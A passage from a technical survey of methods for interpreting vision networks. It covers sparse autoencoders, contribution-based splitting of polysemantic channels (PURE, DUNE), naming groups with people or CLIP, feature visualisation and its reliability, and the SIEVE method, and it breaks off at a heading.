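Sparsity doesn't guarantee that the entries separate fur from grass. With directions of length 1, the position (2, 3, 2) needs 2.24 of fur and 3.16 of grass, so the sparsity penalty is 5.40λ. A single direction pointing at (2, 3, 2) would need 4.12, which lowers the penalty to 4.12λ. If fur and grass occur together often enough, the autoencoder can lower its loss by using an entry for the combination. A person might read that entry as "dog outdoors" and conclude that the layer has a separate feature for it.

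A standard entry is also limited because it is active on only one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that along some direction, striped animals lie between 4 and 6, and other images lie at 1 to 3 and 7 to 9. An entry that is active above 3.5 covers the striped animals but also everything from 7 to 9. Combining it with an entry that is active below 6.5 isolates the striped animals. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that even such combinations fail, however many entries are available, if other images lie in between the examples of the concept.

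### Sparse autoencoders in convolutional networks

Researchers had already found channels in InceptionV1 that detect curves at particular orientations, but some orientations had no channel. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to look for detectors for the missing orientations. Gorton trained one autoencoder on each of five early layers, with two to eight times as many features as the layer had channels. The training data were activations from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, produce weak activations, so she sampled positions with strong activations more often.

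She then showed the network synthetic curves with many orientations and radii. Some entries responded like the known curve channels. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to orientations that had no channel. This is stronger evidence than a row of similar photographs, because the synthetic curves vary one property at a time. She also checked photographs from ten levels of activation instead of only the strongest.

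Other entries split polysemantic channels. One channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its activations came mainly from three entries: one for each orientation, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the double entry was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty on active entries. The double entry became weaker and the two single entries became stronger. This supports her suspicion, but it also shows that the apparent features depend on λ, which sets the penalty, so someone with only the original autoencoder could have reported a double-curve feature.

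Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic test. For two of the layers, she also trained the autoencoder on only part of the layer. InceptionV1 divides these layers into branches with filters of different sizes, and she had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch. When she later trained on all branches of one layer together, she found that many features were spread across them. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, but even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight in the branch she had studied. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this work and still lists automated interpretation and a view of all features at once as future work.

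*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to the averaged last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes. For most classes, one entry dominated. For golf balls, the strongest entry covered the whole ball, and weaker ones responded to its surface texture or to parts of the club. With 100 classes, more entries were active for several classes. The strongest entry late in a network may therefore repeat the class label, as a k-means or HDBSCAN group often does, while the weaker entries might reveal something new.

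### How readable the entries are in transformers

Most tests from 2026 use vision transformers. These networks also divide an image into patches, but each patch can use information from all the others in every layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small window. The mathematics of the autoencoder is the same, but the results may not apply to convolutional layers.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on patches from three transformers: DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. To score an entry, they divided each image into 16 squares and had a model caption each one. They gave a language model the captions and activations for five images that strongly activated the entry, and it named what the images had in common. It then used that name to predict the activations in ten other images, half of them chosen at random.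 The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The autoencoders reproduced 89 to 99% of the variation in the activations, but their average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Reconstruction is easy if enough entries can be active, and the autoencoders trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty had about half of theirs active, which is hardly sparse. The type with the fewest active entries, about 0.8%, scored between 0.28 and 0.43. Top-K autoencoders, with about 20% active, scored between 0.02 and 0.16, below the ordinary type. So autoencoders with fewer active entries didn't reliably score higher.

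The captioning scores also did not agree with other measures of interpretability. For example, they had no strong relationship with a score based on how similar an entry's images are. A captioning score can also be low because captions lose visual detail and the names were often very general. Sixteen people did the same task for two entries, and their scores correlated with the model's at 0.62. That comparison used only 14 images, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

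An autoencoder's score is easier to interpret next to the score of one that has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with random ones of the same design on four layers of CLIP, a transformer trained on images and text. For rarely active entries, it shows photographs at four levels of activation. Some trained entries in two of the layers had a clearer theme than random ones. Many in the other two layers were ambiguous, and the difference was not always sharp.

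Random entries can look meaningful because CLIP itself has been trained. Similar images already have similar activations, so even a random direction may pick out images that share something. The same paper gives an example from a language model. Fixing the directions at random values and training only the rest cut the explained variation from 0.85 to 0.43, but the accuracy of detecting a given concept from the best single entry fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

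*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) gives a more favourable result. It checks how well entries match concepts that people have labelled in photographs of birds and everyday scenes. On CLIP, trained autoencoders clearly beat both an untrained autoencoder and random activations on three of the measures, but the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on another, CKNNA. Both papers could be right, because entries can match labels better than chance on average even when many individual entries are hard to interpret.

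Labels offer only a partial check, since a network may have learned features that nobody labelled. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, therefore test only whether a few entries, added together, can reproduce directions learned from labelled concepts. If the entries can't reproduce any of these directions, there is reason to doubt the rest of the list.

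### Choosing between them

| | k-means | NMF | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Worst of the three simple methods in convolutional networks | Close to PCA | Often very good, but depends on how many entries are active |
| Active entries per item | One | Several, about 6 to 11 of 20 in the networks tested | Set by λ or k, and sometimes far from few |
| Stability | Best between samples of images, though the measure may flatter it | Moderate | Poor: small changes in the settings can give a different list |
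| Cost of learning | Low for one class | Moderate for one class | High, but training works in small batches |
| Cost of a new item | A distance to each centre | A small optimisation | One pass through the encoder |
| Readability | Similar to NMF in two of three human comparisons | Best supported by tests with people | Good examples in convolutional networks, mixed scores in transformers |

The computing needed depends mainly on how much of the layer one wants to describe. Evaluating ICE took about 1,000 hours of computing, but that covered 1,200 classes, three methods and several choices for the number of directions. Explaining one class takes far less. Gorton's autoencoders each trained on 5 billion activations. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) notes that standard algorithms for k-means and NMF don't learn in batches, which makes autoencoders attractive at that scale. Batch versions of both exist,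 though, so this limitation comes more from which versions people usually use than from the methods themselves.

The instability of sparse autoencoders is harder to work around. Rocchi and colleagues point out that many different lists of directions can rebuild the same activations equally well, so we can't use the reconstruction error to pick the right one. *Archetypal SAE* tries to fix this by requiring each direction to be a blend of real activations. *Ablating Archetypes* attributes the reported improvement in stability to identical starting values and the choice of measure, but leaves open whether the restriction has other benefits.

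For a single class in a convolutional network, I would start with NMF. It handles positions with several features, it needs only a few dozen directions, which a person can inspect by hand, and people have matched those directions to images with reasonable success. A sparse autoencoder is better suited to searching a whole layer, as in the search for missing curve detectors, where a specific prediction about each entry can be tested with new images.

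## Splitting channels with several meanings and joining channels with the same one

No single name fits a polysemantic channel, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. Grouping the images that activate the channel can give each meaning its own name, but the channel's activation alone isn't enough to sort them. Suppose the channel adds two upstream channels, one for whiskers and one for headlights, each with weight 1. A cat produces the inputs (5, 0) and a car produces (0, 5), so the channel outputs 5 for both.

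Multiplying each input by its weight gives its contribution to the activation. The contributions here are (5, 0) and (0, 5), which tell the cat from the car. They are the same as the inputs only because both weights are 1. The difference shows up once there is a third upstream channel, which responds to sky and has a weight of 0:

| Position | Inputs (whiskers, headlights, sky) | Contributions | Activation |
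|---|---|---|---|
| Cat indoors | (5, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Cat outdoors | (5, 0, 9) | (5, 0, 0) | 5 |
| Car indoors | (0, 5, 0) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |

The cat indoors is closer to the car (a distance of 7.1) than to the other cat (9) when we compare their inputs. But the two cats have identical contributions, because the sky does not affect the channel.

Contribution-based methods follow the same steps:

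1. Find the images or positions that activate the channel most strongly.
2. For each one, calculate how much every upstream channel contributed.
3. Group these lists of contributions.
4. Treat each group as one meaning, and assign a new image to the group with the nearest centre.

### From activations to contributions

*Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the contributions. It takes the images that activate a channel most strongly, uses k-means to group the activation patterns they produce in that channel's layer, and derives one direction from each group. Channel 35 in the paper's network responds to apples and to sports, and it yielded two directions. Judging by the images that matched each direction best, one corresponds to round shapes with the hollow around an apple's stem, and the other to large green areas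 such as football and baseball pitches. Three of the channel's strongest images showed mainly a net-like pattern, which got no direction of its own.

The weakness of this approach is that a layer's activations describe everything in the image, including things that have nothing to do with the channel. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, group contributions instead. They calculate the contribution of upstream channel i to channel k as

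Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂aₖ/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the upstream activation and the derivative is the rate at which channel k's activation changes with it. If channel k is a weighted sum, the derivative is simply the weight. They did this for the 100 images that most strongly activated each channel in a late layer of three ResNets, and divided the results into two groups with k-means. One ResNet-50 channel split into lipstick and boars, another into printed letters and orcas.

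To compare the two approaches, the researchers cropped each image to the part that activated the channel and used CLIP to measure how similar the crops were. Grouping by contributions separated the crops better than grouping by activations in all three networks, with two, three, four or five groups. It did almost as well as grouping the crops with DINOv2, a separate vision network. The reason can be seen in a channel that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Its images also contain aeroplanes or boats, which change the layer's activations but have little effect on this channel.

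The contributions don't always help. In four ResNet-50 channels, many of the most strongly activating images came from a single class, and grouping by activations put that class in one group and everything else in the other. PURE had the same problem with two of these channels, whose dominant classes were lacewings (an insect) and buckeyes. The comparison also relies on CLIP to measure similarity, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest tests with people as future work.

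### Giving each meaning its own weights

PURE doesn't change the network, so each meaning is only a set of images and a centre. DUNE replaces the channel with several new ones, one per meaning, whose outputs add up to the original. In a convolutional network, it groups individual positions, so two parts of one photograph can belong to different meanings. It scales each vector of contributions from upstream channels to unit length, so that the groups depend on which channels contributed and not on the overall strength of their contributions. It then forms the groups with HDBSCAN.

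To build the new channels, DUNE compares how much each upstream channel contributes to each group on average. If an upstream channel contributes clearly more to one group than to the others, that group's new channel gets the whole weight. If it contributes clearly more to several groups, their new channels share the weight equally. If no group stands out, all the new channels share it. DUNE tries 20 definitions of "clearly more" for each channel and keeps the one that best separates the groups.

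Suppose the upstream channels respond to whiskers, headlights and shiny surfaces, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.5. Cats produce the inputs (5, 0, 2) and cars produce (0, 5, 2). The shiny-surface channel contributes equally to both groups, so DUNE splits its weight. The new cat channel has the weights (1, 0, 0.25) and the new car channel has (0, 1, 0.25). For a cat, they output 5.5 and 0.5, which add up to the 6 that the original channel produces. The sum is exact for any image, because the new weights add up to the old ones. (This applies before the layer replaces negative values with zero.)

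DUNE works only on fully connected layers and 1 by 1 convolutional layers, so it can't split the 3 by 3 filters of VGG-16. Splitting all the units in one late layer of DINOv2 took 26 to 30 hours on a single GPU, with code the researchers describe as unoptimised.

### How well DUNE separates meanings

*DUNE* uses two main measures of separation. "Similarity" is how alike the network's activations are for the 100 images that most activate a unit (a channel or its equivalent in a transformer). "Prediction" is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images, including those that activate it only weakly, and the activations predicted from a single named concept. The table multiplies both by 100 and compares DUNE with Matching Pursuit, one of the better sparse autoencoders in the tests.

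| Network | Units | Similarity | Prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (transformer) | Original | 36.2 | 10.5 | 84.3% |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | DUNE | 64.9 | 34.1 | 84.3% |
| DINOv2 (transformer) | Sparse autoencoder | 56.9 | 31.8 | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | Original | 9.9 | 18.2 | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | DUNE | 32.7 | 18.5 | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | Sparse autoencoder | 30.4 | 33.0 | 86.7% |

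DUNE keeps the model's accuracy because its new units add up to the old ones. Any division of the weights, even a random one, would do the same, so the accuracy isn't evidence that the new units represent separate meanings. A control is better evidence. When the researchers divided the weights of DINOv2 at random, the similarity was 35.7 and the prediction score was 13.4, both close to those of the original units, so having more units doesn't explain the improvement.

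The results for ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network in the tests, are much weaker. The images that activated each channel most strongly became more alike, but a single concept predicted the new channels' activations hardly better than the original ones'. Three vision-language models also compared sets of top images from six methods and ranked DUNE fourth, behind three of the four sparse autoencoders. The sparse autoencoders reduced this network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so DUNE's exactness gave it little advantage. For a convolutional layer, being able to trace each new channel to known weights is therefore a stronger reason to use DUNE than clearer meanings.

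The DINOv2 tests also include a version that groups activations instead of contributions. It scored higher than DUNE on similarity (80.1) but lower on prediction (25.7). The high similarity is unsurprising because this version forms its groups in the same space that the similarity score uses to compare images. It also builds its new units differently from DUNE, so the lower prediction score may not come from the grouping alone.

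### When a split is warranted

Two groups of contributions can have the same meaning. Suppose a channel detects dog heads by adding the outputs of two upstream channels, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The contributions are (5, 0) and (0, 5), the same as for the cat and the car. Any channel that recognises an object from several sides has to combine several causes, so grouping by cause can split the channel into views of one object. The split correctly describes how the activation arises, but it would be wrong to report the channel as having two unrelated meanings.

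Clustering doesn't determine how many meanings a channel has. k-means with two groups splits every channel, even those with one meaning. In ResNet-50, Dreyer and colleagues found that splitting made the crops in each group noticeably more alike for only a few hundred of 2,048 channels, which suggests that most channels had one main meaning. In one test with DINOv2, DUNE split 673 of 768 units. The networks are very different, but the settings also affect the number of groups. HDBSCAN chooses this number for each unit, but the researchers adjusted the minimum group size or the number of positions to match the total number of new units to that of the sparse autoencoders. The average number of groups per unit therefore depends partly on the researchers' choices and isn't an estimate of how many meanings a unit has.

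In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) found a possible case of over-splitting in the language model Gemma-2-2B. They studied features from transcoders, small networks that imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. For each feature, they grouped texts by which earlier features and words had contributed to its activation. This produced an average of 1.05 groups per feature in the first layer they studied, 4.5 in layer 7 and about 3 in layers 12 and 21.

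The texts that activated one feature in layer 12 fell into several groups, each with its own theme. When Golimblevskaia and colleagues kept only the words that contributed most, the groups followed a common pattern. The feature responded to references to particular things, such as things already mentioned or phrases with "the" or "this". They suspect that their method finds both main causes and variants of them, and they call for more work on settings that avoid splitting features too finely.

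One way to test for over-splitting is to change only the property that seems to separate the groups, for example by mirroring a photograph of a left-facing dog. If the channel stays active and the photograph moves to the right-facing group, the two groups show different views of a dog head and can share a name. No such small change would move a photograph from the cat group to the car group.

The same kind of test could help where pictures alone are ambiguous. One ResNet-50 channel responds to toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both contain triangles. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, which would support splitting the channel. If drawings of plain triangles also activate it through the same upstream channels, the channel more likely has one meaning that CLIP's comparison does not detect.

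Under-splitting is the opposite error, in which one group contains several meanings. Two of Dreyer and colleagues' channels seemed to have three meanings each, so dividing each channel into two groups left at least one group mixed. One can test for this by adding another group and measuring how the average distances within and between groups change. The table compares three equally common, clearly separate meanings, whose contributions are (5, 0, 0), (0, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), to a single meaning whose examples are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 12.

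| Example | Distance | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate meanings | Within groups | 2.8 | 0 |
| Three separate meanings | Between groups | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| One gradual range | Within groups | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| One gradual range | Between groups | 6.0 | 5.3 |

Adding a group makes the groups tighter whether a channel has three separate meanings or one gradual range, so tighter groups alone don't justify another split. With three separate meanings, the distance within groups falls to zero and the distance between groups stays the same, whereas with one gradual range, the extra group divides a continuous set and the distance between groups falls. Dreyer and colleagues saw the distance between groups fall for many channels as they added groups, which they also read as a sign that most channels have one meaning. Real data won't be as tidy as these examples. The left-facing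 and right-facing dogs would also look like separate meanings by this measure, so it helps to use the mirroring test as well.

Keeping the whole hierarchy of groups also avoids relying on a single number of groups. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) also multiplies inputs by weights, in a transformer, then repeatedly joins the most similar groups until those left are more than 0.5 apart. Groups that join early are likely to be variants of one meaning, while groups that join late or not at all are more likely to have separate meanings.

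The choice of images also affects how many meanings a channel appears to have. The ResNet-50 channel that responds to snow at high activations and dog-like animals at lower ones might seem to have one meaning if the selection contains only its 100 strongest images. Golimblevskaia and colleagues address this by sampling from the full range of activations. DUNE usually requires 1,000 positions per group, so it would also miss a meaning that appears in only 800 of the selected positions.

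### Joining channels that respond to the same thing

Several channels can also respond to the same thing. Listing them separately makes a layer seem to contain more distinct features than it does. Splitting channels can add to this duplication. *DUNE* notes that it splits each unit independently, so new units from different originals may represent the same concept.

*NeuroCartography* (Park et al., 2021) groups channels by how much their feature maps overlap, because two channels that are active in the same places in many images probably respond to the same thing. A simple way to calculate the overlap is to mark the positions where each channel is strongly active, then divide the number of positions they share by the number where at least one is active. If channel A is active at positions 1 to 4 and channel B at positions 2 to 5, they share three of five positions, an overlap of 0.6. The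 count should cover many images, because two channels can easily overlap by chance in one.

Two channels can also overlap heavily because they detect different features that occur in the same place. A channel for fur and a channel for dog heads will both be active on most dog heads. Photographs of fur rugs would distinguish them, because only the fur channel should respond. The opposite problem occurs with channels for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which may hardly ever be active at the same position. Joining channels by overlap would leave these two separate, although a person might call both "dog head".

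Polysemantic channels cause more trouble because they can link unrelated channels. Suppose one channel is active at 100 cat positions, another at 100 car positions, and a third at all 200. The third channel has an overlap of 0.5 with each of the first two, which don't overlap with each other. If the algorithm joins any two channels with an overlap of at least 0.5, all three end up in one group, and cats and cars get the same name. Splitting the third channel first avoids this, because its cat part can then join the cat channel and its car part the car channel.

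Joining channels for interpretation doesn't require removing any of them from the network. Two channels can overlap almost completely and still differ in strength, or feed later layers through different weights. *DUNE* suggests removing units that are highly correlated with others if the duplicates are a problem, but warns that the remaining units would no longer reproduce the original activations exactly. Giving the duplicates a shared name without changing their weights avoids this problem.

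## Showing a group to people and giving it a name

Whichever algorithm forms a group, its output is a list of images, image parts or channels. Someone then has to look at the members and write down what they have in common. Nobody looks closely at 300 pictures, so the name depends heavily on which ones the display includes. The following procedure deliberately includes pictures that could prove a name wrong:

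1. Show four sets of pictures: the most central members, members near the edge of the group, a random sample of members, and the non-members closest to the group.
2. Mark the region of each picture that caused the activations.
3. Show the group's activation profile, meaning the usual activation of each channel and how much it varies, next to the profile of all the probe images.
4. Write a name that fits the random members but not the close non-members.
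5. Give the name to someone who hasn't seen the group, and check how well they can predict which new images will join it.

### Why central members flatter a group

Suppose a group contains 180 zebras, 75 tigers and 45 striped deckchairs. The twelve most central members could all be zebras seen from the side, because central members resemble the average more than the others do. A viewer would then name the group "zebras". Twelve random members would include about seven zebras, three tigers and two deckchairs, so a viewer might name it "stripes" instead. A random sample of twelve would miss the deckchairs about 14% of the time, compared with about 2% for a sample of 24.

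Members near the edge of a group and the closest non-members help show the limits of the common property. Suppose a group containing zebras is named "stripes". If the closest non-members are horses without stripes, they support the name. If they include more zebras, the name also covers images outside the group. But HDBSCAN often leaves similar images out of a group, so this alone doesn't show that the layer treats those zebras differently.

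Experiments on single channels show that extreme examples can make a channel seem easier to understand than it is. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then asked which of two new photographs activated it more. When the new photographs were also extreme, people were right about 80% of the time across nine networks. When the researchers repeated the test on two versions of ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile of the channel's activations. The channels that people understood best with extreme photographs were not reliably the ones they understood best with less extreme ones.

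Part of the drop is unavoidable, because less extreme photographs differ less in how strongly they activate the channel. The examples also stayed extreme, so the experiment doesn't show whether a more varied selection would have helped. But clearly, people who can recognise a channel's strongest images may not know how it responds to ordinary ones.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used a similar task. People tended to do better with nine examples than with one, and when they also saw images that activated the channel least. This supports showing contrasting images alongside a group, although the least activating images come from the opposite extreme. Images just outside the group are harder to tell from its members and more useful for deciding where its name should stop applying.

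### Marking the region and showing the profile

To mark the region covered by a group of positions, it is enough to colour those positions. Pooling discards locations, so a group of whole images based on pooled activations does not show which regions to mark. One solution is to go back to the feature maps from before pooling, choose the few channels on which the group differs most from other images, and highlight where those channels are active.

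The highlighted place may not be the cause of the activation. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied a sparse autoencoder entry in a vision transformer that was most active on a patch of background floor. They called it "despair". They traced the activation backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the image had contributed, and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The entry was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

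To check such estimates, they started with a blank image and inserted patches of the original, beginning with those that seemed to contribute most to the activation. This restored the activation better than inserting the most active patches first. They also inspected 100 entries per layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14% were most active away from the evidence that caused the activation. Such entries were rare before layer 9.

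The displacement should usually be smaller in a convolutional layer, though the wide, overlapping patches still allow some displacement. Hiding the marked region, or everything outside it, is a simple way to check whether that region is responsible.

The activation profile can reveal a mixed group that looks uniform in pictures. Suppose a channel has an average activation of 0.5 in a group. If most members have activations between 0.45 and 0.55, the channel is a consistent part of the pattern. If half the members are near 0 and half near 1, a name based on that channel would be wrong for half the group. If the average over all the probe images is also 0.5, the channel doesn't distinguish the group.

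### A viewing tool and a naming study

Bäuerle and colleagues built a tool for looking at groups, called the NAP Magnifying Glass. It has three views:

- The overview represents each group in a layer by its most persistent images. Users can filter the groups by label or by the network's prediction.
- The comparison view places selected groups side by side, including groups from different layers or networks. It shows all their members and the average, quartiles and range of each channel.
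- The image view follows one photograph through the network and shows every group that contains it.

An icon marks images that the network misclassified. The overview shows only a group's most central members, which is the same weakness as in the example of the twelve zebras, but the comparison view corrects this by showing every member. Neither view shows the images just outside a group, so a user has to look those up separately.

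The researchers took the groups from four of the paper's figures, removed the names, and asked eight machine-learning practitioners to give each group a short title. The participants largely agreed. One group of handwritten digits received titles like "straight line" and "straight one", and most participants called another group "animals that can fly" or "winged animals". The researchers based the names in the paper on these answers, except in the final layer, where they used the network's predictions.

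They describe the study as small and informal. The groups also came from figures meant to illustrate the method, so people might agree less about randomly chosen groups.

Agreement on a name shows that the displayed pictures share something people notice and describe in similar words, but that may not be why the group formed. People tend to name the animal and ignore the ground, so eight people could all write "zebras" for a group that formed because of the grass. If the eight gave unrelated names instead, there would be little reason to trust any of the names.

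Similar names can also lead to different predictions. An ostrich has wings but can't fly, so photographs of ostriches would help decide whether to call the group of animals "winged animals" or "animals that can fly". The final step of the procedure tests names more systematically. Suppose someone uses only a name to sort 100 new images, half of which belong to the group. The other half should be close to the group, since almost any name could separate butterflies from kitchens. Guessing would get about 50 right. If the person gets 85 right with "winged animals" and 60 right with "animals that can fly", "winged animals" is the better name.

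### Making a picture of a group

Feature visualisation makes a synthetic image that produces a chosen activation, instead of searching for a photograph that does. It usually starts from random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase it, and repeats. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that the plain version often fills the image with fine, high-frequency patterns. A common remedy is to shift and rotate the image slightly at random between steps, which favours patterns that still produce the activation after such changes.

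Synthesising an image of a group requires a target that represents all its members, such as their average activation vector v. The simplest approach is to maximise h · v, where h is the activation vector that the image produces. But this can favour an image that strongly activates only some of the channels. Suppose the average is (3, 4), with 3 for stripes and 4 for grass. An image that produces (3, 4) scores 25, while one that produces (12, 0), which is all stripes, scores 36.

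*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* therefore maximises

(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ,

which is the same score multiplied by the cosine similarity n times. With n = 1, the image with both features still scores 25, but the one with only stripes drops to 21.6. The researchers also found that rescaling the activations to remove correlations between channels can improve the pictures, though they don't fully understand why.

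As with the averaged cells of an activation atlas, the picture may blend features that no member combines.

These pictures can suggest useful hypotheses. *Probing the Probes* compares two ways of learning a direction for a concept, one of which uses outlines of the object. The pictures for the directions learned with outlines showed less water around boats and less road around cars. This suggests that the other directions had picked up more of the background. One could test this by changing the backgrounds of real photographs.

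### How reliable the synthetic pictures are

Borowski and colleagues found that natural photographs, which they had included as a simple baseline, helped people predict a channel's activation better than synthetic feature visualisations did. People correctly chose which of two new photographs activated an InceptionV1 channel more strongly 92% of the time after seeing example photographs and 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People also answered faster and more confidently after seeing photographs. With a single example, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

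That experiment had only ten participants, but a follow-up with 23 gave the same main result. Experts did no better than other people. The researchers also compared channels chosen for their clear synthetic images with randomly chosen ones, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

One argument for synthetic images is that they isolate the cause of an activation. A photograph of a dog contains both its eyes and the rest of its face, while a synthetic image might show only the eyes. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering one of two places in a photograph with a square. Participants chose which version still activated the channel more. They were right 60% of the time without any examples and about 67% with synthetic images, but photographs and other kinds of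 example helped about as much (66 to 67%).

In a larger comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues also found that photographs were more helpful to people than synthetic images in every network tested with both. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they could justify. Synthetic images were considerably more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input, but still less helpful than photographs.

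A synthetic image can also be entirely misleading. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that could distinguish photographs from the images that arise during feature visualisation. For a unit that responded to feathers in photographs, feature visualisation then produced an image of a doughnut. They could also make the images show the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they made the images for all 512 channels in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Both methods require tampering with the network, so they matter mainly to someone inspecting a network they didn't train.

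Their other test used an unaltered InceptionV1. For each class, they compared the activations from its synthetic image with those from photographs of the class. They scaled similarity so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Similarity was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. A synthetic image of a cat can therefore activate the output for "cat" while producing quite different activations from a photograph of a cat in the earlier layers.

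The test covered images made for the network's final layer. The result may not apply to images made for a group in a middle layer, because they pass through fewer layers. Researchers can make the same comparison for any group by checking whether the synthetic image and the group's members also produce similar activations in earlier layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that a channel's maximum generally doesn't determine its other activations. Suppose two channels reach their maximum of 10 on the same synthetic image, but on ordinary photographs of stripes, one has an activation of 9 and the other 0. Someone who sees only the synthetic image can't tell the channels apart. The proof means that a correct interpretation isn't guaranteed, but most interpretations could still be right, and people in the experiments did predict activations better than chance. The researchers recommend using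 synthetic images to explore a network but not to confirm an interpretation, and always showing them alongside real images.

### Newer methods for making pictures

MACO, a 2023 method for generating synthetic images, sets the strength of each level of detail to values from typical photographs and optimises only how the details are arranged. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test in which 174 people predicted the effect of covering part of an image. Their accuracy depended on the kind of visualisation they saw and on the network. The test compared MACO with older synthetic images and with no examples, so it doesn't show whether MACO is better than photographs.

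*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generates an image by matching the activations of real reference images, rather than by maximising an activation. The references can be the crops that most activate a channel. The method adjusts a synthetic image until each channel in several layers has a similar distribution of activations to the one in the references. This discourages patterns repeated all over the image, because they would produce too many high activations. For channels in the middle of a network, the method also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the channel under study. This should keep grass out of a picture for a channel that responds to beaks.

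VITAL's images are much easier to recognise than MACO's. CLIP correctly identified the class of 66.6% of the images VITAL made for ResNet-50, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also received higher ratings, and people described them in words closer to the correct class.

This is weaker evidence about the network than it may seem. For channels inside the network, participants rated how well the synthetic image matched real crops that strongly activated the channel. VITAL uses such crops as references, so it optimises for a good match. Because it needs these crops, anyone who can make a VITAL image already has real images to show, and the VITAL image would need to improve on them.

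Görgün and colleagues raise a related problem. When a method uses an image generator to make feature visualisations look realistic, it is unclear which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator. Their method avoids a generator, but its reference images influence the visualisation in a similar way. If every reference shows a zebra on grass, the contribution weights have to remove the grass, so errors in those weights make the picture less reliable.

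### Naming a group automatically

A layer can contain hundreds of groups, which makes naming them by hand slow. A common shortcut uses CLIP, which converts both images and text into vectors and gives an image and a fitting description similar vectors. The program compares every image in the group with every name in a list:

score(name) = average over the group's images of cos(image vector, name vector).

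The group gets the name with the highest average similarity to its images. Suppose a group contains two images of zebras and one of a deckchair. "Zebra" has similarities of 0.31, 0.30 and 0.14, an average of 0.25. "Stripes" has a similarity of 0.27 to each image, so the group is named "stripes" even though "zebra" fits two of the images better.

The scores depend only on the pictures and CLIP. The network under study affects the scores only by determining which pictures are in the group, so a high score doesn't show what made the activations similar. The program also returns a name for every group, even if the list contains no suitable one or the pictures have nothing in common. A name chosen this way therefore needs testing on new images as much as one written by a person.

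### SIEVE: testing a name with generated images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, add such a test. Their method, SIEVE, names single channels in the second-to-last layer, and it uses groups to allow for channels with several meanings:

1. Select channels with a clear preference. A channel qualifies if the 99th percentile of its activations is more than ten times the median. Take the 20 images that activate it most.
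2. Crop each image to the region where the channel is most active, and cluster the crops. The silhouette score determines the number of clusters.
3. Use CLIP to choose the two best names for each cluster from a fixed list.
4. Give each name to a text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, and generate a set of new images.
5. Run these images through the network. The activation rate is the share that activate the channel more strongly than 99% of the probe images do.
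6. Discard names with a rate below the average, and calculate the average again for those that remain.

Generating images from candidate names can help choose between them. For one channel in a ResNet-18, the photographs with the highest activations suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Images generated from "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for "small round beards".

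On ResNet-50, SIEVE had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect using the same list of names. Ji and colleagues also measured the rate with parts of the method removed:

| Version | Average activation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete SIEVE | 86.3% |
| Without clustering | 81.5% |
| Without selecting channels | 77.9% |
| Without verifying names | 72.9% |
| Without any of these steps | 45.6% |

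### Whether the comparison favours SIEVE

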